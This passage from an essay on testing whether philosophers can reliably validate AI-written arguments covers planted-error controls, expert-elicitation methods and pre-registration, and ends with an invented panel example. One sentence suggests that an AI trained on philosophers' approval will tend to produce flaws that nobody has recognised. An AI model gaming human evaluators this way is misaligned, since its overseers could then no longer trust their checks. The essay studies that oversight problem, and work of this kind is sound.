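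The BMJ trial included no sound papers, which makes one of its results hard to interpret. The self-taught reviewers recommended rejecting the second paper 92% of the time, compared with 76% for the untrained group, so they accepted bad papers a third as often (8% against 24%). If they would have accepted sound papers as often as the untrained group, training made their acceptance three times stronger as evidence that a paper is sound. But if training also cut their acceptance of sound papers to a third, the strength of that evidence didn't change. Finding more of the planted errors doesn't settle this, because a reviewer who writes down more complaints will find more of those errors.

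Some newer tests of AI reviewers do include controls. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and also gave the AI reviewers a clean copy of each paper. The errors were subtle, clear or blatant, and no copy had more than four. The best systems found 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning, and most systems had false-alarm rates below 10%. These errors differ too much from those in the medical trials to show that AI reviewers outperform human ones, but the design is a good model for philosophy.

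Finding sound control items is harder than it seems. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) contains 50 theorems from one of the best mathematics journals, which people translated into a computer-checkable language and reviewed. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. In another seven cases, the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. If published mathematics contains such gaps, a philosophy essay that three colleagues think is sound may contain worse ones.

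Organisers can also create flaws by accident. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a critic who had to withdraw an objection to one of OpenAI's proofs. PDF text-extraction software had dropped a bar over a symbol, which turned a probability of failure into a probability of success. The objection was correct for the altered formula. A lost negation sign would likewise reverse a claim in philosophical logic, so organisers should check the exact files that assessors will receive.

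### One argument in two versions

The best control for a flawed argument is the same argument without the flaw. If the two versions are otherwise identical, any difference in how philosophers rate them must come from the flaw or from chance, even if both versions share some weakness that nobody has noticed. The following argument is about which beliefs support which others. An inferred belief is one that a person reached by reasoning from other beliefs. Both versions begin like this:

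1. Every inferred belief rests on at least one other belief.
2. If that other belief is also inferred, it rests on a further belief, and so on down the chain.
3. Suppose that no such chain runs in a circle or goes on forever.
4. Then every chain ends in an uninferred belief, such as a belief about what one can see.

The sound version concludes: "So if no chain runs in a circle or goes on forever, every inferred belief ultimately rests on at least one uninferred belief."

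The corrupted version concludes: "So if no chain runs in a circle or goes on forever, there is at least one uninferred belief on which every inferred belief ultimately rests."

The corrupted conclusion doesn't follow, because different chains of inference can end in different places. Someone may infer that it has rained from seeing a wet street, and that the neighbours are home from hearing their music. Neither observation supports the other conclusion. Drawing the corrupted conclusion is the same mistake as inferring that some woman is everyone's mother because everyone has a mother.

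Philosophers who think that beliefs can support one another in a circle can still accept the sound version, since its conclusion is only about what would follow if beliefs couldn't do this. Most philosophers would spot the invalid step at once in a numbered list. In a real test, the step would appear in the middle of a long essay, where it might be followed by the claim that a single doubt could undermine everything we have inferred.

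Organisers could plant other kinds of flaw in the same essay:

- Equivocation: the essay introduces "basic" to mean uninferred, then later uses it to mean beyond doubt.
- Misreported source: the essay cites Wilfrid Sellars as a defender of the view that experience can justify beliefs all by itself, when Sellars is famous for attacking it.
- Wrongly dismissed counterexample: the essay claims that all inferred beliefs share one foundation, mentions the wet street and the neighbours' music, and replies that the case doesn't count because both beliefs belong to the same person.

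The misreported source need not damage the argument, so organisers should score it separately. It may also be the hardest error to catch. In the astrophysics papers, the one AI reviewer that had to retrieve and read the cited papers found 47% of the citation errors, while no other system found more than 27%. Philosophers will probably check few citations if they have to go to a library to do it, so organisers who want to measure judgment rather than diligence could supply the cited pages.

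A panel member might read ten essays. Six would be the AI's real arguments, and four would come from different test pairs, two sound and two corrupted. Each member should see only one version of a pair, chosen at random. All ten essays need the same format and a similar style, or panel members will learn to recognise the tests. Because of what Emerson and colleagues found, organisers should also plant the same kind of flaw in arguments for opposite conclusions, and ask panel members beforehand which conclusions they favour.

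### Scoring the reports

Philosophers should mark the first step they reject, explain why, and say whether a small repair would fix it. Complaining that the argument "moves too fast" or objecting to the right sentence for the wrong reason shouldn't count as finding the planted flaw. Two scorers who don't know which version the philosopher read can judge whether the explanation matches the planted flaw. Two researchers did this in the BMJ trial and agreed closely on how many errors each reviewer had found.

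The simplest measure of false alarms is how often readers of the sound version object to the step that is flawed in the other version. Philosophers will also object to other steps, and somebody has to decide which of those objections are good. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge flagged 29 errors in AI-written proofs, and two experts agreed with 26. In the other three cases, the judge had compared the proof with a longer one by a human author and mistaken a harmless omission for a missing case. Philosophers who know the standard presentation of an argument could make the same mistake when they read an unusual presentation of it.

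Asking whether an argument has any defect would produce many false alarms, since nearly every philosophical argument leaves something out. *SnapJudge* (2026) tells its AI judge to assume that every published proof has defects and to measure how much work it would take to correct the proof. Of the 17 proofs in which human reviewers had pointed out a flaw, the judge rated 12 at 5 or higher on a severity scale from 0 to 10, compared with 2 of the 13 that reviewers had called correct. First Proof's organisers asked their referees to count a revision as major if a competent mathematician's repair would still need checking, which is a more practical test that philosophers could also use.

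An assessor should also be able to say that they didn't check a step. Sienicki and Sienicki keep "verification incomplete" separate from both a confirmed error and a clean result. On a form without that option, unread pages would count as approved.

Recording how long reviewers spend on each essay is useful mainly for comparing the test essays with the real ones. If philosophers spend an hour on each test essay and 20 minutes on each of the AI's own, the detection rate from the test won't apply to their verdicts on the AI's essays. Time spent isn't a measure of quality, since the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment were slower but equally swayed. Reviewers' time also matters in itself. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that the third round of First Proof made the burden of reading incorrect proofs part of the evaluation.

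A small test can show that a panel is bad but not that it is excellent. If philosophers catch all 20 flaws in a test, their true detection rate could still plausibly be as low as 86%, so an acceptance might have a likelihood ratio of only about 7. The ratio doubles from 10 to 20 as the detection rate rises from 90% to 95%. Organisers who want to claim a ratio of 20 need the panel to catch about 60 flaws without a miss.

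### When philosophers dispute the flaw

Philosophers may deny that a planted flaw is a flaw. One could defend the corrupted argument about belief by saying that every inference depends on trusting one's own reasoning, which is therefore the common foundation. This defense adds a premise to the argument, but they might think it obvious enough to leave unstated.

The best reply is to have a separate group of philosophers agree in advance on which changes ruin the argument. They read the corrupted versions without knowing what was changed, then see both versions and judge each change. Organisers keep only the pairs on which all of them agree. Experts' judgments have already served as an answer key in mathematics. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested AI proof checkers on 16 of the First Proof solutions, 13 flawed and three correct. Its answer key was the 24 separate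 errors that referees had reported.

Requiring experts to agree on the flaws in advance works, but it makes the test easier. First Proof's referees argued over whether to reject one submission or ask for major revisions, because it relied on a claim they thought was probably true but couldn't find in the literature or quickly prove. A test that requires agreement would leave that submission out. In philosophy, the flaws that divide experts may matter most, and a panel will detect them less often than undisputed flaws.

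### Consent and goodwill

Planted errors also waste the time of reviewers, who are usually unpaid, and a philosopher who discovers the trick may refuse to referee again. Greenhalgh, who hadn't known about the experiment, complained in a letter that such studies strip peer review of its social context and build in their designers' assumptions.

Organisers can avoid most of this by asking philosophers to consent to unspecified controls. They say at the start that some essays may have been altered, but not which ones, how many or how, and they explain everything afterwards. Schroter and colleagues told reviewers that the test papers were part of a study. Knowing this may not change how reviewers behave. One group in Godlee's trial didn't know it was in a study, and the groups didn't differ significantly in how many weaknesses they noticed. In another trial, van Rooyen, Godlee and Evans also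 found no sign that reviewers behaved differently because researchers were watching.

Philosophers who know that a text may have been sabotaged might well be more suspicious than those who know only that they are in a study. This would be welcome if they also checked the AI's real arguments more carefully. But the detection rate would then apply only to panels that expect controls, so organisers should include a few controls in every panel instead of testing philosophers once and relying on the result for years.

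Consent also affects who takes part. Only 48% of the reviewers the BMJ researchers approached were eligible and agreed. Those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer major errors than those who stayed (2.11 against 2.67) and had recommended rejection less often. A panel of willing philosophers may be better at finding flaws than the profession as a whole. This matters if the organisers want to generalise to philosophers who endorse an AI's position after reading it on their own, but not if they want to know how far to trust that panel's verdict.

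### Mistakes unlike the planted ones

If planted flaws are errors that a good undergraduate could catch, a high detection rate is weak evidence that reviewers would catch the mistakes a strong AI makes. Such an AI is unlikely, for example, to confuse "every belief rests on some foundation" with "a single foundation supports every belief".

Organisers can make the flaws more realistic by studying how AI arguments fail. The First Proof referees often found that solutions explained routine steps in meticulous detail but rushed the hardest one, justifying it with "standard arguments" or citations to papers that didn't contain the claim. A similar philosophy paper would define every term carefully, answer three weak objections at length, and dismiss the serious one in a sentence. Gaps like this may be harder to notice than false statements. *For the record*, a review of machine-drafted medical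 notes, suggests that doctors may have particular trouble noticing omissions because they have to recognise what isn't there.

Organisers could also collect real mistakes from the AI's discarded drafts, or ask another AI to plant flaws that are as hard to see as possible. Either would be better than inventing slips by hand. Even then, organisers can plant only flaws that somebody has recognised, while an AI trained on philosophers' approval will tend to make flaws that nobody has recognised. Organisers should therefore treat the measured d as an upper limit.

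### False premises

The most serious difficulty is that many wrong positions in philosophy follow validly from a false premise rather than resulting from a slip. If organisers planted the premise that only pleasure and pain matter morally, and marked philosophers down for accepting it, they would have to assume that it is false. But whether it is false is one of the questions people want the AI to help answer.

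Some premises are uncontroversially false, so they are safe to plant in a test essay. The essay can misstate an experiment's result, misreport a theorem in decision theory, or claim that a principle has no counterexamples when nearly everyone accepts one. For instance, it might assume that any justified true belief is knowledge, which most philosophers have rejected since Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963. But philosophers already know those counterexamples, so catching the premise doesn't show that they would recognise a false premise that nobody has yet refuted.

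Organisers can't solve this problem by adding panels, consent forms or better flaws, and it could greatly reduce the value of a good test result. Suppose philosophers have a d of 0.8 for flaws that organisers can plant, but only 40% of the AI's unsound arguments contain such a flaw. Suppose the other 60% fail solely because of a contested premise, and philosophers accept these arguments as readily as sound ones. Philosophers then accept unsound arguments 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 = 68% as often as sound ones, so the likelihood ratio of an acceptance is about 1.5 instead of 5. Even if they caught every flaw that could be planted, the ratio would rise only to about 1.7.

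## Panels that record judgments before experts influence one another

Planted errors cannot show how philosophers would handle a premise that the whole field disputes. For such premises, organisers can rely only on philosophers' own judgment, so they should at least record each philosopher's view before the others can influence it. Researchers have developed procedures for this since the 1950s, though mostly for estimating quantities, such as how a koala population will change.

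### What people do with one another's estimates

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested how much harm even mild influence can do. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities had registered in 2006. Each student sat alone, answered every question five times and earned money only for accuracy. Between answers, the students saw the group's average for two of the questions, all 12 estimates for another two, and nothing for the remaining two.

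When students saw other people's estimates, their own estimates moved closer together, but the groups did not become significantly more accurate. Their error fell slightly, partly by luck. Most students had guessed too low and a few wild guesses had made the average too high, so moving towards the average took people closer to the truth. Yet the students became more confident, even though the true answer ended up nearer the edge of a group's range.

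The members of a group can converge without making the group's average more accurate. The squared error of the group's average equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose a thesis is true, so that the ideal credence (degree of confidence) is 1, and two philosophers give it 0.5 and 0.9. Their squared errors are 0.25 and 0.01, which average 0.13, and the variance is 0.04, so the group's average of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.09. If the two talk and both settle on 0.7, their average squared error will fall from 0.13 to 0.09, but the group's average will still be 0.7.

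The participants were students estimating quantities, and the effects were weaker on easier questions. Lorenz and colleagues presume that people follow one another even more on matters of opinion, but they didn't test this.

Influence can also improve a group's judgment. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reproduces the Zurich results in a mathematical model and concludes that the effect of influence depends on how diverse and accurate the group was to begin with. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect also depends on whether a few members have most of the influence. *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* is the most useful of these papers for a panel. It argues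 that seeing other people's votes improves a group's decision if everyone has first voted independently, and makes it worse otherwise.

### Delphi, IDEA and the classical model

The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, keeps experts apart throughout. A facilitator sends them the questions, collects their private answers, and returns a summary with anonymous reasons. The experts revise their answers, and the facilitator repeats the process until the answers stop changing much. Nobody has to contradict a famous colleague in public or defend an earlier answer to save face. But the summary shows everyone the majority view, much as the group's average did in Zurich, so a Delphi panel can still converge on a mistake.

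The IDEA protocol, which Hemming and Burgman (2018), in *Who to Trust?*, explain for ecologists, adds discussion but doesn't ask for consensus. Its name stands for four steps:

- Investigate: each expert studies the question and privately gives a first estimate. For a quantity, this means a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the range contains the truth.
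- Discuss: the facilitator shows everyone the anonymised estimates, and the experts compare evidence and clear up differences in how they read the question.
- Estimate: each expert privately gives a second estimate.
- Aggregate: the organisers combine the second estimates mathematically, so nobody has to negotiate a joint answer.

Experts make their first estimate privately so that they don't follow the first speaker, and their second privately so that they don't agree just to end the meeting. The discussion helps when experts disagree only because they have understood the question differently, a problem that Delphi handles less well. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the protocol on 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, with 76 participants in eight groups. When the outcomes were known, the groups'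 pooled estimates had almost always beaten those of individuals, and the second round had improved on the first.

Delphi and IDEA usually give every expert equal weight, but the classical model, which Roger Cooke developed for risk analysis, weights experts by their performance on test questions. *Progress with Out of Sample Validation* (Cooke and Colson 2015) describes the procedure. Besides the questions of interest, each expert answers about ten "seed" questions from their own field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. They give a range for each answer, and the organisers score the experts on calibration and informativeness.

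A well-calibrated expert's 90% ranges should contain the true value about nine times in ten. If only four of ten ranges do, the organisers can be fairly sure the expert is overconfident, because a calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 7,000 sets of ten. The informativeness score rewards narrow ranges, since otherwise an expert could score well by saying that a bridge will last between a day and a million years. The calibration and informativeness scores together set the expert's weight.

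The case for testing experts is strong. In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 applications were statistically accurate. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, they found that weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 32 of those 33 studies, but they set and tested the weights on the same seed questions. When they set the weights on 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest, performance weighting did better in 26 studies.

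Some of the benefit doesn't depend on weights. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that combining experts' full ranges improved predictions by 58% with performance weights and by 29% with equal weights, compared with averaging the experts' best guesses. For a philosophical thesis, the nearest equivalent is asking philosophers for a probability instead of a yes or no, which organisers can do without knowing any answers.

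### Four months of argument about human extinction

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a panel of 169 forecasters argued at length about questions nobody can check yet. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then worked with others from their own group (specialists or "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate short-range forecasts), then worked in mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning. The organisers paid for persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts.

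According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist ended up with a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster with 1%. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither group materially changed the other's views. They find this less puzzling if people seek evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them. Philosophers face even less risk of being embarrassed by events than these forecasters do.

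Other explanations are less gloomy. Many specialists already held considered views and had probably heard the main arguments. Participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format. One had waited over a week for replies and by then no longer remembered the details clearly, and another had wanted to set up calls instead of using comment threads.

A follow-up in 2023 removed some of these obstacles. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were sceptical. Over eight weeks they read, wrote and held video calls, and each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%.

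Even that five-point fall may not have been a response to argument. Of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts, three attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to give AI risk after GPT-4's release. Without their explanations, an organiser might have counted all six as persuaded by the sceptics. A panel of philosophers should therefore record reasons along with credences.

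Organisers can also use the tournament to judge how much experts usually change their views. If philosophers are no more or less confident in a thesis after reading an AI's argument, that is weak evidence that the argument is bad, because people on such panels often don't change their minds. If most of them shift by 30 points in an afternoon, that is unusual, and a good argument is only one possible explanation.

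### Weighting philosophers without an answer key

The classical model can't be applied to philosophy unchanged, because its seed questions need known answers and should resemble the questions of interest. The known answers in philosophy are mostly about logic and what people have written. Organisers could try three substitutes.

Organisers could ask panellists how likely each of 20 short arguments is to be valid, or test them with planted errors. Both tasks have known answers, so they can be scored much as in Cooke's model. But the resulting weights may favour philosophers with formal training. Suppose four logicians give a thesis about promising a credence of 70% and eight ethicists give it 40%. With equal weights the panel's average is 50%, but if each logician counts three times as much as an ethicist, it is 58%. The validity test doesn't show that the logicians know more about promises.

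By late 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, so the institute could check whether forecasters' accuracy was related to their views on the long-term risks. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports correlations close to zero. Weighting people by their record would therefore have done little to settle the main dispute, even though the resolved questions and the long-term ones both called for forecasts. Judging whether an argument is valid and judging an ethical question probably differ more than those two kinds of forecast do.

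Organisers could instead ask each panellist to predict which objections the others will raise, and how many will raise each one. These predictions can be checked as soon as the panel reports. A philosopher who predicts well understands the debate, and can still disagree with everyone by seeing a flaw and correctly predicting that nobody else will mention it. But a panellist could also do well just by sharing most philosophers' views. The Forecasting Research Institute says that people who are good at predicting others' forecasts tend to make more accurate short-range forecasts themselves, but that the link with long-range accuracy is unclear. Even a firm link in forecasting might not hold in philosophy.

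The remaining substitute is consistency. Organisers could give panellists the same case twice, some days apart and in different words, and see whether their verdicts change. The framing experiments suggest that many would. Verdicts that change deserve less weight, but consistency doesn't show that a verdict is correct. A philosopher who rejects every claim about duties to the dead will be consistent even if such duties exist.

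Consistency is more useful as a measure of the whole panel. If rewording the thesis moves the panel's average credence by eight points, a six-point rise after reading the AI's argument is hardly worth reporting.

Reputation is no better as a substitute. In a few studies where experts rated each other, their ratings correlated negatively with measured performance, and weights based on citations did about as well as equal weights. It seems best to weight philosophers equally in the main analysis and use the substitutes only as a minimum standard. The organisers can exclude someone who accepts half the invalid arguments, provided they set that rule before seeing the person's verdict on the thesis.

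### Choices to fix in advance

That last condition is an example of what pre-registration adds. Pre-registration means publishing the questions, sampling, measures and analysis before collecting any data. Recording early judgments alone would stop panellists from influencing one another, but organisers could still choose how to read the results.

The wording of a question can greatly affect the answers. A commenter on the institute's announcement pointed out that, in a public survey connected with the tournament, people gave extinction risks about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought that experts would be less affected. In philosophy, "Does a promise still bind after the person it was made to has died?" and "Is it wrong to break a promise to the dead?" could get different answers, and an organiser who had asked both could report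 only the more favourable answer.

Sampling gives organisers as much freedom. They can invite philosophers known to like a certain kind of argument, or replace those who decline with more sympathetic people. The skew can also be unintentional. In Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026), Brian Leiter calls the judges good but notes that they lean towards technical areas, where language models might be expected to do better. A registered plan should name the population, draw panellists from it at random, and say how to treat dropouts. According to another commenter, 51% of the specialists dropped out of the persuasion tournament, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the philosophers who find an argument tedious leave before the final vote, the vote will overstate the panel's support for it.

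The same answers can make a crowd look wise or foolish, depending on which average is used. When students in Zurich estimated the population density of Switzerland, the true figure was 184 people per square kilometre. The arithmetic mean of their estimates was 2,644, the median was 130, and the geometric mean, which extreme guesses affect much less than the arithmetic mean, was 132. Lorenz and colleagues had good statistical reasons for using the geometric mean, but a plan should still specify which average will be used and what result will count as success.

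Finally, organisers should promise to publish failures. Suppose a true thesis has a 60% chance of passing a panel and a false one 10%, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 6. If a developer can run ten separate panels on a thesis and announce only that it passed one, a false thesis will pass at least one panel 65% of the time and a true one almost always. The ratio falls to about 1.5. With a public register, readers could see the other nine panels and decide what to infer from any that never reported.

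### Three judges and an encyclopedia

At least one small test of AI philosophy announced most of its rules beforehand. Jacob Pfau set it up to resolve his question *Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?* on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. In late 2025, Pfau planned to recruit three judges who had philosophy degrees or were studying for one. Each would read short summaries of four unfamiliar ideas, three from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and one from an AI, and rank them by how impressed they would be if a peer had thought of each. The question would resolve as Yes if at least two judges didn't rank the AI's idea last.

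Publishing the rules early let other people improve them. One trader pointed out that Pfau could help the AI by picking dull encyclopedia entries, so Pfau changed the plan so that each judge would choose and summarise the entries for the next judge. Pfau, who was also betting, promised to stop trading before the test began.

The threshold was low, though. If the judges ranked the ideas at random, each would pass the AI three times in four, and at least two of three would do so 84% of the time. Pfau's rough model gave about a 60% chance of Yes for an AI whose ideas lost three out of four comparisons with encyclopedia ideas. Pfau thought this was too high, and the model does treat each judge's three comparisons as independent, even though the same AI idea appears in all of them. Still, a test like this can't distinguish well between good ideas and mediocre ones. If the chance of Yes is 84%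 for an AI that matches the encyclopedia and 50% for a clearly worse one, the better AI is only 1.7 times as likely to get a Yes.

Under the plan, Pfau would also pick the AI's ideas most likely to succeed, with no limit on how many to discard, and reserved the right to make minor changes. A draft of the judges' instructions went up in mid-December, with comments requested by the next day. At that point, traders put the chance of Yes at about 16%. They were forecasting the judges' verdict, so the figure is not evidence of how the judges ranked the ideas.

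Even a unanimous Yes would be evidence only that the AI's ideas were impressive, which is all Pfau set out to test.

### Twelve philosophers and one thesis

Suppose a panel that does aim at validation is given an AI's argument that a promise still binds after the person it was made to has died. The AI argues that if you break a promise to a living person who never finds out and loses nothing, you still wrong them, so a promise's force doesn't depend on how breaking it affects that person. Death only puts the person beyond being affected, so the promise keeps its force.

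The organisers register a plan, draw 12 philosophers at random from a list of ethicists, and take them through these steps:

1. Each panellist privately gives a credence in the thesis, before seeing any argument.
2. They read the argument without knowing its source, write down their reason for accepting or rejecting it, and give a second credence.
3. They read the strongest objections, which philosophers outside the panel have supplied, and give a third.
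4. They discuss the argument together, then privately give a fourth.
5. They guess the source, learn that an AI wrote the argument, and give a fifth.

A written reason counts as "tested" if it names a step of the argument and tries it on a new case, raises a specific objection, or repairs a fault. Two scorers decide this without seeing the panellists' credences. The plan defines success as at least half of the panellists whose credence starts at 50% or below being above 50% after the objections and having given a tested reason.

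The invented results below are percentages.

| Panellist | Before | After argument | After objections | After discussion | After source | Written reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | Tried the argument on a promise to someone in a permanent coma |
| 2 | 40 | 70 | 65 | 65 | 65 | Tried to explain the secret case by damage to trust, using a promise nobody else knew about, and failed |
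| 3 | 20 | 45 | 55 | 55 | 55 | Doubted that death changes so little, then repaired the step |
| 4 | 40 | 75 | 45 | 45 | 45 | Called the argument clear and convincing |
| 5 | 35 | 65 | 60 | 65 | 65 | Restated the argument correctly |
| 6 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 65 | 65 | Gave no specific reason |
| 7 | 50 | 55 | 50 | 65 | 65 | Restated part of the argument |
| 8 | 40 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 65 | Found the opening example plausible |
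| 9 | 50 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 45 | Restated the argument, trusting its summary of the literature |
| 10 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | Already held the view, for other reasons |
| 11 | 60 | 35 | 35 | 40 | 40 | Objected that the dead can't release anyone from a promise |
| 12 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | Already held that nobody can wrong the dead |

The thesis fails by the registered standard. Ten panellists started at 50% or below, and only panellists 1, 2 and 3 met both conditions. A developer who saw only the first and last credences could still report that support had risen from two of the 12 philosophers to eight.

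The rises of those three and the fall of panellist 11 most clearly count as assessment, because all four worked on a particular step before hearing from colleagues or learning the source. Panellist 11 matters as much as the others, because a panel that recorded only endorsements would miss a philosopher who liked the thesis less after reading the case for it. Their reasons could still be bad, since someone may test a premise carefully and draw the wrong conclusion.

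Panellist 4 raised their credence by 35 points after reading the argument, then lowered it by 30 after reading the objections, so the second credence mostly reflected how persuasive the argument was. The drop is also hard to interpret, because the objections may have persuaded panellist 4 just as easily as the argument did.

Panellist 5 is harder to classify. Restating an argument correctly takes some understanding, and panellist 5 kept the higher credence after the objections, but nothing shows that panellist 5 looked for a mistake. The organisers could ask panellist 5 whether a promise to a club still binds after the club has disbanded. A good answer would suggest that panellist 5 understands the reasons beyond what the text says.

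Panellists 6 and 7 moved to 65% only after the discussion, which left five of the 12 at that figure. They may have found panellist 3's repair convincing, or they may have noticed others moving towards 65% and followed them. One panel isn't enough to tell which, but with more panels the organisers could show some philosophers only their colleagues' reasons and others only their colleagues' credences. If the credences alone moved people as far as the reasons did, the discussion would be producing conformity.

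The two 20-point changes in the last column cancel out, so the panel's average stays at 55% and the number of endorsements stays at eight. Anyone who looked only at the totals would conclude that the source made no difference. Panellist 8's rise looks like deference. Panellist 9 had trusted the argument's summary of the literature and might reasonably trust it less after learning who wrote it. That could justify returning to the original 50%, but not falling to 45%, because learning that the case for a thesis is worthless doesn't normally make the thesis less likely than it seemed before one heard the case. The extra five points may be a reaction to AI, or noise.

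Panellists 10 and 12 gave the verdicts they would have given without the AI. If the organisers had not recorded a first credence, they would have counted panellist 10 as one of the argument's successes.

Changes in odds are more informative about the argument than final credences, which also depend on what each philosopher thought beforehand. Panellist 1 went from 30% to 60%, or from odds of 3:7 to 3:2, so the argument and objections together multiplied the odds by 3.5. They divided panellist 11's odds by about 2.8. The geometric mean of the multipliers for all 12 panellists, measured after they had read the objections, is about 1.5. A multiplier of 1.5 would raise a prior probability of 0.3 to 0.39.

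Multiplying the 12 factors together instead would give more than 130 to 1, but this would treat each philosopher's judgment as separate evidence. They all read the same argument, so the effective number of experts is well below 12. The factors are also the philosophers' own estimates of the argument's strength, and only control items can show how far to trust them.

Philosophers who have written down a credence of 20% may be reluctant to write 70% an hour later, so organisers could skip the first credence for a random half of a larger panel and see whether the two halves' later credences differ. They should also ask a separate group for repeated credences with nothing to read in between, to measure how much credences change without new reading. A panel of 12 is also small. If three out of ten philosophers meet the standard, the true share among similar philosophers could plausibly be anywhere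 from 7% to 65%, so the organisers would need several panels to learn much about the profession.
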